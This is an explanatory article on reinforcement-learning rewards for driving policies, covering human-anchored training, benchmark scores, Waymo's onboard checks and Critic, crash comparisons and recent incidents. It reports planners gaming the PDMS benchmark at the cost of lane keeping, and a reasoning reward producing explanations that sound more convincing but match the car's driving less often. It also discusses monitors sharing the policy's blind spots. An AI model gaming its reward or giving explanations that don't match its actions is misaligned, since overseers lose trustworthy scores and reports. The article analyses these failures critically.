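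For example, suppose three paths have expected rewards of 5, 7 and 9 and risks of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. With a risk limit of 0.05, the policy takes the second path, because the third exceeds the limit. If the policy instead maximized a weighted sum of reward and risk, the third path's higher reward could outweigh its risk.

This arrangement makes exploration easier, because the policy never has to discover how to follow a lane. But the policy can't perform an emergency swerve that no proposal contains, so the proposals matter as much as the reward. Engineers can add paths from a conventional planner to the proposals. Booher and colleagues report training the system in simulation and then successfully transferring it to a fleet of real vehicles.

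### Thirty minutes of human driving

Waymo's policy needed a large collection of recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would be enough if self-play supplied the rest of the experience. They call their method "spiced" self-play.

The reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Gigaflow, by comparison, used nine separately tuned terms. Before self-play begins, a small network learns to imitate human drivers from a set amount of data, and the team then freezes it. This network is the anchor, τ. The policy π trains from scratch to minimise

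L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ·E[D_KL(τ ‖ π)]

The first term is the usual PPO loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward. The second is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for departing from the anchor. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(a)·log[τ(a)/π(a)]

Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 0.8 in some situation and carries on with probability 0.2. A policy with the same probabilities incurs no penalty. The penalty is 0.19λ for a policy that brakes half the time and 1.91λ for one that brakes only 5 per cent of the time. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only where the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

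The average covers situations that the policy gets into, including ones that no human driver in the data encountered. This gives the policy guidance after it has drifted, although the anchor may be unreliable there. Using human driving as the base policy in this way resembles the remedy that *Correlated Proxies* suggests for reward hacking.

The experiment used nine-second scenes from Waymo's public recordings, so 30 minutes of driving is about 200 scenes, or 0.04 per cent of the training set. Self-play added about 63 years of simulated driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The researchers then tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes, where it controlled one car while everyone else followed their recorded movements.

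| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. But the car left the road more than twice as often, and the share of scenes in which it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road barely changed, rising from 96.7 to 96.8 per cent. The human data mostly replaced collisions with departures from the road, though a collision is usually worse than touching the edge of the road.

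The collisions also became less severe. The largest change in a vehicle's speed at impact fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the change exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3 per cent of the unspiced policy's collisions, against 2.0 per cent with the anchor, and exceeded 5 miles per hour in 61.6 per cent of the unspiced policy's collisions. The 23.3 and 61.6 per cent figures imply an average change of at least 2.4 metres per second, but they report 2.10, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

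With the anchor, the cars took 64 steps on average to finish, compared with 38 (3.8 seconds) without it. In the researchers' videos, the spiced cars kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in, and yielded at junctions, although the reward did not specify any of these behaviors.

### What replayed traffic can't test

In a replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so they never misread its intentions, brake in surprise or wave it through. A replay can therefore test whether the car avoids people who behave as they did in the recording, but not whether people could predict what the car will do, which was the main worry about training on a reward alone.

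Replay can also make harmless behaviour look dangerous. If the car goes more slowly than the original driver did, the recorded vehicle behind will run into it, so the researchers counted at-fault collisions separately. With 30 minutes of data, collisions of all kinds fell only from 2.7 to 2.0 per cent, while those not blamed on the policy roughly doubled, from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. Many of these may have happened because replayed cars don't brake for a slower vehicle. But some could result from hesitant driving that would also cause trouble on a real road, and the at-fault figure excludes them.

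The team also trained policies directly against replayed traffic, which doesn't react to the car being trained. These policies had at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replayed scenes, a lower rate than any spiced policy. When copies of them drove together and could react to each other, however, their collision rate was 0.8 to 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for the policy spiced with 30 minutes of data.

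The spiced policies still had at-fault collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of 200 scenes chosen for their difficult interactions. In some of these collisions, a replayed car cut in so abruptly that it was almost impossible to avoid. Cornelisse and colleagues say that how well the policies would perform on real roads remains an open question.

### A larger model of human driving

An anchor can also have much more information than the policy it guides. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) trained a large model on Waymo's recordings and used it to guide a small policy. The large model receives data on the whole scene, while the small policy receives data only on its surroundings. They aimed to create realistic traffic for testing driverless cars.

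The large model guides the policy through a reward and a KL penalty. At each step, the policy receives a reward of log π_ref(a|s), where π_ref(a|s) is the probability the large model gives to the chosen action. The KL penalty, D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), swaps the two sets of probabilities used in the spiced version. If half of human drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that always goes right would receive a penalty of only 0.69 under SPACeR, because going right is normal. Under the spiced version, the penalty would grow without limit as the policy's probability of going left approached zero. SPACeR's version mainly discourages actions that people rarely take, while the spiced version also discourages the policy from dropping any of the actions that people do take.

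Waymo's realism test compares simulated driving with human driving, and higher scores are better. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and the large model 0.766, but SPACeR runs about ten times as fast as the large model. Chang and colleagues also found that, with the anchor in place, they could drop the reward for reaching a goal without losing performance. That reward had encouraged cars to accelerate unnaturally.

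A more realistic driving policy is not always safer, though. In the spiced experiments, the imitation model trained on 52 days of data had the highest realism score, 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the policy spiced with 30 minutes of data. But the imitation model had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the spiced policy.

### Adding a reward to camera-based models

The policies described so far receive the positions of other vehicles directly. Many recent systems start from a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images, processes text and outputs a path. Developers first train it on recorded driving and then improve it with a reward.

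*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to an imitation-trained driving model in CARLA, using closed-loop simulation, in which each action affects what the car meets next. It froze the model's vision and language parts and used PPO to learn small corrections to the planned path and speed. On 36 routes of one to two kilometres, the imitation-trained model finished none successfully. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded on 25 per cent, and the average share of a route it covered rose from 21 to 47 per cent.

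On another benchmark, with routes of about 150 metres and one hazard each, a similar imitation-trained model succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time, and the version with reinforcement learning, built on the same underlying network, succeeded 68.2 per cent of the time. The gain was large on long routes and tiny on short ones, which suggests that the reward mainly helped with errors that build up. But long routes would be harder even if errors did not build up, because a car with a 67 per cent chance of handling each hazard would get through ten in a row only about 2 per cent of the time. The two benchmarks also contain different hazards.

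### Alpamayo-R1

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short explanation of what it is about to do and then plans the next six seconds of driving. For example, it might write that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers. The company had 80,000 hours of recorded driving from 25 countries and paired 700,000 video segments with explanations written by people or, more often, by other AI models.

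Imitation taught the model to produce plausible explanations, but they sometimes mentioned things that weren't in the scene or didn't match the planned path. At one stop sign, the model wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never continued. Nvidia therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning with three rewards:

- *Reasoning.* A large reasoning model compares the explanation with a reference and grades it from 0 to 5.
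- *Consistency.* The model earns 1 if the explanation matches both the steering and the speed of the planned path, and otherwise 0.
- *Trajectory quality.* This part penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky movement.

The model generates several answers for each scene, and a group-relative update favours those with above-average rewards. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its imitation-trained version, so that it doesn't exploit errors in the rewards. The training therefore uses human driving again, by keeping the model near both the human driver's path and the policy learned by imitation.

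Nvidia tested the rewards on a small version with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Average distance from human path | Explanation grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

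Rewarding only the explanations improved the grader's ratings of them, but the model followed them less often. Someone reading the explanations to understand the car would have found them more convincing even though they were a less accurate guide to its driving. The consistency reward fixed this mismatch, and the reward for trajectory quality produced most of the reduction in close encounters.

The model was trained to increase these same grades and consistency scores, so their improvement was expected. The fall in close encounters is more informative, although the third reward penalised something similar.

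In the same work, a model that writes explanations left the road 35 per cent less often than one that only plans paths, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. These reductions don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. The test used 75 simulated scenes, so the fall in close encounters, from 4 to 3 per cent, amounts to about one scene.

Nvidia also put the model in a test car, where it drove through city streets without human intervention. The model took 99 milliseconds to produce each plan, fast enough for real-time driving. The company concludes that the improvements in simulation carried over to the road, but it doesn't report how far the car drove, and it didn't test the imitation-only version on the same streets. The test therefore shows that the model can control a real car, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made the model safer on the road.

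### Training on the test score

Many developers take the reward from a benchmark, most often NAVSIM's PDMS, which combines safety gates with terms for progress, margin and comfort. *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (2026) uses PDMS as one of four parts of a reward. In the first stage of *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026), the planner generates a group of plans for each scene, and the planning reward for each plan is its PDMS.

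Suppose a planner proposes four plans: a brisk, safe one that scores 1.00, a cautious one that scores 0.92, one that stands still and scores 0.58, and one that hits a cyclist and scores 0. The usual group-relative update gives them advantages of 0.95, 0.75, −0.11 and −1.59, so training favours both good plans and strongly discourages the collision. In an easier scene, two brisk plans might score 1.00 and two cautious ones 0.92, giving advantages of 1 and −1. Training then discourages the cautious plans nearly two-thirds as strongly as it discouraged hitting the cyclist. Once a planner seldom crashes, most groups look like this second one, and training is mainly about progress.

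Developers then usually report the PDMS on new scenes. This checks whether the planner has merely memorised the training scenes, but not whether it does well on things that PDMS doesn't measure. Before a planner is trained on PDMS, a high score suggests that it may also do well on those things, since good drivers tend to do well on both. After that training, the planner may have raised its score without driving better.

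In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu and colleagues looked for such changes in published planners. Each table cell gives the value after imitation, followed by the value after reinforcement learning, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Planner | PDMS | Extended score | Driving in the right direction | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (smaller version) | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.834 → 0.854 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 |
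| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.852 → 0.855 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.854 → 0.873 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.715 → 0.812 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 |

All four planners improved on PDMS. The first three became worse at keeping to their lanes, which PDMS does not measure, and the first two went the wrong way more often. Their extended scores, which count both faults, rose by less than their PDMS. NoRD improved on every measure in the table, perhaps because its imitation-trained version had so much room for improvement. Qwen-Drive's reward also favoured staying near the recorded human path, and its lane keeping fell the least of the first three. However, the planners differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the human data.

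ReCogDrive's plans also became rougher. Their average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, while the simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. NAVSIM scores how the car moves when a controller follows the plan, and its controller smoothed out much of the roughness, which a different controller might not do.

PDMS is still useful to developers. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems' PDMS with their scores on a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.90. The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which came third on PDMS but fifth in CARLA. Its cautious driving gave it the best safety figures on NAVSIM, but CARLA penalises driving too slowly.

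Eight systems are a small sample, and the result compares different designs. Even if the ranking holds across designs, raising one planner's PDMS may not improve its driving, because a proxy that correlates with the true reward can stop doing so once a system optimises it.

NAVSIM also scores a single four-second plan, so it doesn't test how planners handle the consequences of their earlier mistakes. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compared a camera-based planner with two that had no camera input. The gap between the camera-based planner and the other two grew substantially when they had to replan repeatedly, even over the same short period.

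### Moving a released planner to another car

*Beyond the Benchmark*, published in November 2026, tests what happens when developers adapt a published model to a different vehicle in a different city. Researchers at Toyota and the University of North Texas recorded 13.2 km of downtown driving. They fine-tuned the planner on human driving from part of this area, then applied reinforcement learning with an extended PDMS that also covers stop signs, pedestrian crossings and people directing traffic.

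In these tests, the planner drove in video that an AI model generated from the vehicle's recordings, not in a real car. The tests covered 90 events of four seconds each. In half of these events, the original planner had failed when the researchers scored single plans.

| Training | Score for single plans | Successful events | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
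| Imitation of local drivers | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then reward for whole plans | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reward for driving in generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation, then human-anchored reward | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The usual method, in the third row, led to the worst driving although it scored highest on the benchmark. There were only 90 events, so the drop from 84.4 to 78.1 per cent is a difference of about six events, but the gap between the third row and the last is about fifteen.

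Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to the first half-second of each plan. The planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so the car follows only the beginning of each one. After imitation, plans started 0.64 metres per second faster than the car was going, and after training on the score the difference was 0.70. If each plan added 0.70 metres per second, the car would gain almost 5 metres per second over seven plans. This extra speed barely affects the score. When the researchers made the first segment of recorded human paths 1 metre per second faster, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average.

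Their remedy is to score what the car does over several plans in a row. The camera images still come from the recording, but the car's speed and position follow the planner's own decisions. This is an approximation, since the images don't change when the car strays, but over a few seconds the car stays close to where the human was. Each practice drive takes 0.9 seconds, compared with 17 seconds when generating new video.

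The human anchor is a second factor in the reward. A plan keeps its full reward if its opening change of speed is safe and within about 1 metre per second of the range that human drivers use in similar conditions. Beyond that margin, the reward falls by up to half. After this training, plans started 0.07 metres per second slower than the car was going.

Most of the improvement came from scoring repeated plans, which raised the success rate to 94.4 per cent without the human anchor. Adding the anchor increased the number of successful events by less than one. Human data made a bigger difference in the earlier imitation stage. When the researchers skipped that stage and applied the same human-anchored reward directly to the released planner, it succeeded in 84.8 per cent of events and stalled in 14.1 per cent.

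Rewarding whole plans did not cause harm in every setting. On 180 events from NAVSIM's own data, the same recipe raised the success rate from 88.3 per cent after imitation to 89.6 per cent and cut collisions from 4.4 to 3.1 per cent. The human-anchored version reached a success rate of 90.9 per cent. A gain on the benchmark may therefore carry over to one setting and reverse in another, and the benchmark score alone is not enough to predict which.

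A released model can also fail on a new vehicle before planning begins. The researchers tested published object detectors on recordings from three real sets of cameras. On a five-camera car, one detector scored 0.041 out of 1 for finding vehicles, even with the correct camera measurements. It missed most of the traffic, and no driving reward could have made up for that. The detector had learned to estimate distance partly from an object's vertical position in the image, which depends on the height of the camera. It was also set up for two images a second but received ten, so its memory covered too short a time. Correcting for the cameras and the timing raised its score to 0.420 without any retraining.

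## How deployed driverless cars are checked

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so it can't rely on a safety driver to correct a badly trained policy. Instead, a second program in the car checks each planned path, other software and staff review the driving, and government agencies can restrict where the cars go. These checks protect the public from a faulty reward only if they catch dangerous driving that the reward didn't penalize. Some depend on the same sensors or models as the policy, so they can make the same mistakes.

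### What companies disclose about training

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops. In the inner loop, the driving policy, which Waymo calls the Driver, practises in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, software flags poor driving on real roads and Waymo generates better alternatives for the Driver to learn from. Waymo tests the retrained Driver in simulation before releasing it.

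Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the simulation has to be closed-loop because replayed traffic can't react to the Driver. The same problem affected Waymo's 2022 study of imitation and reward.

Tesla uses reinforcement learning for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires an attentive human driver. Its April 2026 release notes, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. Tesla improved how the system handles small animals partly by "adding rewards for better proactive safety", and how it handles traffic lights by training on hard cases from customers' cars. The June notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) repeat the line about the upgraded stage. Tesla doesn't say what the added rewards measure or how it weighs them against progress.

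In China, the software supplier Momenta and the robotaxi company Pony.ai have also described reinforcement learning as part of their training.

Neither Waymo nor Tesla has published the reward function behind its cars on public roads. Knox and colleagues calculated how much crash risk published reward functions allow, but outsiders can't do the same for these cars and have to judge them by how they drive.

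### A second program that can reject a path

Waymo's onboard validation layer compares every path the Driver proposes with physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo said such caution is needed because even the best AI models hallucinate and a car has no refresh button.

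A simple physical check might compare the car's stopping distance with the clear road ahead. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If a lorry is standing 25 metres ahead and the Driver's planned path holds the car's speed for another half-second, the car will have only 17.5 metres left. The layer should reject that path, however high the policy's predicted reward for it.

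But the layer can't take the lorry into account unless the lorry is detected. Waymo derives the Driver from a large "foundation model", which combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. According to Waymo, the same model produces candidate paths and signals for validating them. If the model fails to detect the lorry, the Driver may propose driving on and the layer may approve. Waymo describes the layer as independent, and it may have other inputs, but it could still be wrong at the same time as the Driver.

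Suppose the Driver proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 plans and the layer misses 1 in 100 of those. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in a million plans. If half of the dangerous paths come from an object that neither program detects, one gets through about once in 20,000 plans.

The layer also uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so part of the check may have been learned from a reward that has its own flaws. Fixed rules are easier to inspect but cover only the cases their designers thought to include.

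Waymo's cars can also request help from a human agent in unusual situations. This is most useful when the car detects that it needs help. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it may not send a request.

In Tesla's supervised system, the person at the wheel is the last check. People don't share the software's blind spots, but supervising is monotonous. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that attention fades and that many drivers trust such systems too much. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body.)

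### Software that grades the driving

Waymo's Critic is a group of models that analyse driving on the road and in simulation for unsafe or illegal behaviour and for lesser faults, such as a jerky turn or uncomfortable braking. (It is different from the critic in Gigaflow, which predicts the return.) It can sort through millions of miles of driving a week, which leaves engineers free to study the hardest cases. As Waymo describes it, the Critic's reviews influence what the Driver learns next and whether a fix passes its tests, but the Critic doesn't stop a moving car.

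Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Critic isn't fully independent of the Driver, because Waymo builds both from the same foundation model. If that model can't distinguish a police officer's signal from a pedestrian's wave, the Critic may not recognise that the Driver responded badly.

The Critic also provides feedback for the reinforcement learning in the inner loop, so the Driver could learn behaviour that the Critic scores too highly. The Critic would then make the same mistake when checking the result. Similarly, planners trained on the NAVSIM benchmark scored higher while their lane keeping got worse. Waymo could reduce this risk by using separately trained Critics for training and testing, but it hasn't said whether it does.

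Waymo has other evidence, including feedback from riders and communities. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that a major change, such as a safety-relevant software update or a new city, must meet before release. These criteria are a better check on the reward when they rely on evidence that the training didn't use.

### A model of a careful driver

To decide whether the Driver should have avoided a crash, Waymo needs an idea of what a good human driver would have done. In June 2026, it introduced a computer model for this purpose, the Reference Driver (ReD), which it developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026).

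ReD is based on the idea that drivers constantly predict what will happen next and act to avoid being surprised. They react quickly when a prediction fails suddenly, such as when the car in front brakes hard, and more slowly when danger develops gradually. An earlier model, described by Waymo (2022), therefore had no fixed reaction time. It represented a driver who is always sober and watching the hazard, and mainly predicted when that driver would respond. ReD also models how the driver updates beliefs about other people's intentions and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both.

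Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van. If, in a simulation of the scene, ReD stops in time and the Driver doesn't, the Driver has fallen short of the standard. If neither could have stopped, the Driver's emergency braking probably wasn't the problem. ReD can also slow down before the child appears, as a careful person might on a street full of parked vans, so a comparison can show that the Driver's mistake came earlier.

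ReD is a standard for judging the Driver, and Waymo doesn't describe it as a reward. If Waymo trained the Driver to beat ReD, it would become a reward in practice, and the Driver might learn to exploit unrealistic features of the model. ReD also can't show whether a car obeyed a law when no collision was likely. Waymo helped define the standard that its own product has to meet, but Nature Communications published the research, and other researchers can use the code for non-commercial work.

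### 271 million miles

Simulated tests can miss whatever the simulator leaves out, so crash records from real roads are an important check on the other tests. Waymo compared its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those expected from average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are approximate, calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

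| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The counts include crashes that were other people's fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo's researchers limited it to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They also gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely within a city.

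The researchers counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as these drivers if researchers compared it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo raised the human rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported, which gave 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for its own cars. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower. Waymo made no such correction for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags.

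Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between it and the benchmark of 58. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent. Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so only about three deaths would be expected if average human drivers covered this distance. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a separate result on fatal crashes.

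### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison using data from 2021 to 2024. They started with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from all the companies running driverless cars. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded two incidents with incomplete descriptions and any that weren't real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736.

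The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They judged 22 per cent of the crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, the Waymo cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers. They had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

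Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. They also call the method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

IIHS reports reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but this is based on very little driving. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction for San Francisco, but its figure covers only injuries and includes later driving. Waymo also weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, whereas IIHS compared the cars with human drivers across the whole urban area, which probably includes quieter places.

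### What the comparisons leave open

Both comparisons use all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. They show whether replacing typical driving would prevent crashes, not whether Waymo drives better than a careful person. Waymo can't easily calculate a crash rate for careful drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

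A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo compared Waymo's cars against a stricter benchmark, human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. According to Waymo, these newer cars had fewer claims than average, but Waymo's rate of injury claims over 25 million miles was still 90 per cent lower than theirs.

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 183, were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, and this category had one of the smallest reductions, at 48 per cent. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. The figures don't support the idea that Waymo's cars are rear-ended more often than human-driven cars, though sudden or unusual braking might contribute to some of these crashes.

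Some Waymo cars are also empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo accepts that this accounts for part of the benefit, but argues that the effect can't be large. Its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and crashes that set them off were 95 per cent rarer than for human-driven vehicles. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the human mileage data aren't detailed enough to adjust for time of day.

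The group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's existing for-hire drivers and reported fewer injury crashes for Waymo but a higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Andrew Miller, a transport newsletter writer, says this finding is wrong. For-hire drivers are a sensible comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says no public data cover these drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. Waymo also has so few serious crashes that a few more, or a different definition of "serious", could change its rate considerably.

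None of these results applies to other companies. They must report crashes but not mileage, and without mileage nobody can calculate their crash rates, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains. IIHS wants NHTSA to make every company disclose its mileage, and Waymo supports better reporting requirements.

The writer David Zipper raises a different objection, that driverless cars make mistakes people wouldn't, such as driving into floodwater or through a crime scene where police have drawn their guns. In response, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* raises the question of how often this happens. The injury figures used to compare Waymo with human drivers already include such mistakes when they lead to an injury crash, but not otherwise.

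### Tesla's rolling stops

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a feature in a test version of Full Self-Driving let them pass stop signs without stopping. It worked at junctions where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles per hour, if the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

NHTSA was concerned that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and disabled it with a software update.

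Tesla had designed the cars to roll through stop signs and had chosen the speed limit and other conditions for doing so. There is no evidence that the cars learned the behaviour through reinforcement learning. Imitation learning could produce the same fault, because many human drivers roll through stop signs too.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus as children got off. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that its lights and sign weren't visible from the car. Austin's school district had counted about 20 violations by early December, including several after Waymo changed its software to prevent them.

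That month, Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis, according to Northeastern Global News' *How safe are self-driving cars really?* (2025). Waymo acknowledged that the software could let a car pass a stopped school bus, and issued a software update as the remedy.

No public evidence connects this failure to a training reward. The reward might have omitted the school-bus rule or given it too little weight against progress. The car might instead have failed to recognise the signals, as Waymo said of the Atlanta case, or the simulator might have contained too few school buses. The onboard validation layer, which is supposed to check compliance with traffic law, evidently didn't prevent every violation, perhaps because it lacked the same information that the Driver lacked.

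The law requires cars to wait for a stopped school bus in case a child steps into the road. A collision check wouldn't help much here, because the road beside the bus can be clear.

### The freeway closures

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

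California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas.

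Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed work zones. It resumed freeway rides later in the year, so its tests had evidently not shown that the fix was reliable.

Waymo told Potter that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries and called the episodes "largely isolated". The crash comparison couldn't have revealed this danger, since it excludes freeways and ends in June. Even if it included freeways, it would count only crashes, so a car that drove past construction workers without hitting anyone would add to the total of safe miles.

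Before it lets the cars back on freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It hasn't attributed the incidents to a reward function. A car might enter a closure because it didn't recognise the cones, or because it recognised them but had learned to give too much weight to progress. The attempt to pass the patrol cars could have similar causes. If training had not included a police traffic break, the policy might have treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles to overtake.

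Waymo's logs could help separate these explanations. If the car's record of the scene didn't include the closure, perception is the likelier cause. If it did, engineers could retrain the policy with different reward weights and replay the scene in simulation to see whether the car still drove into the closure.
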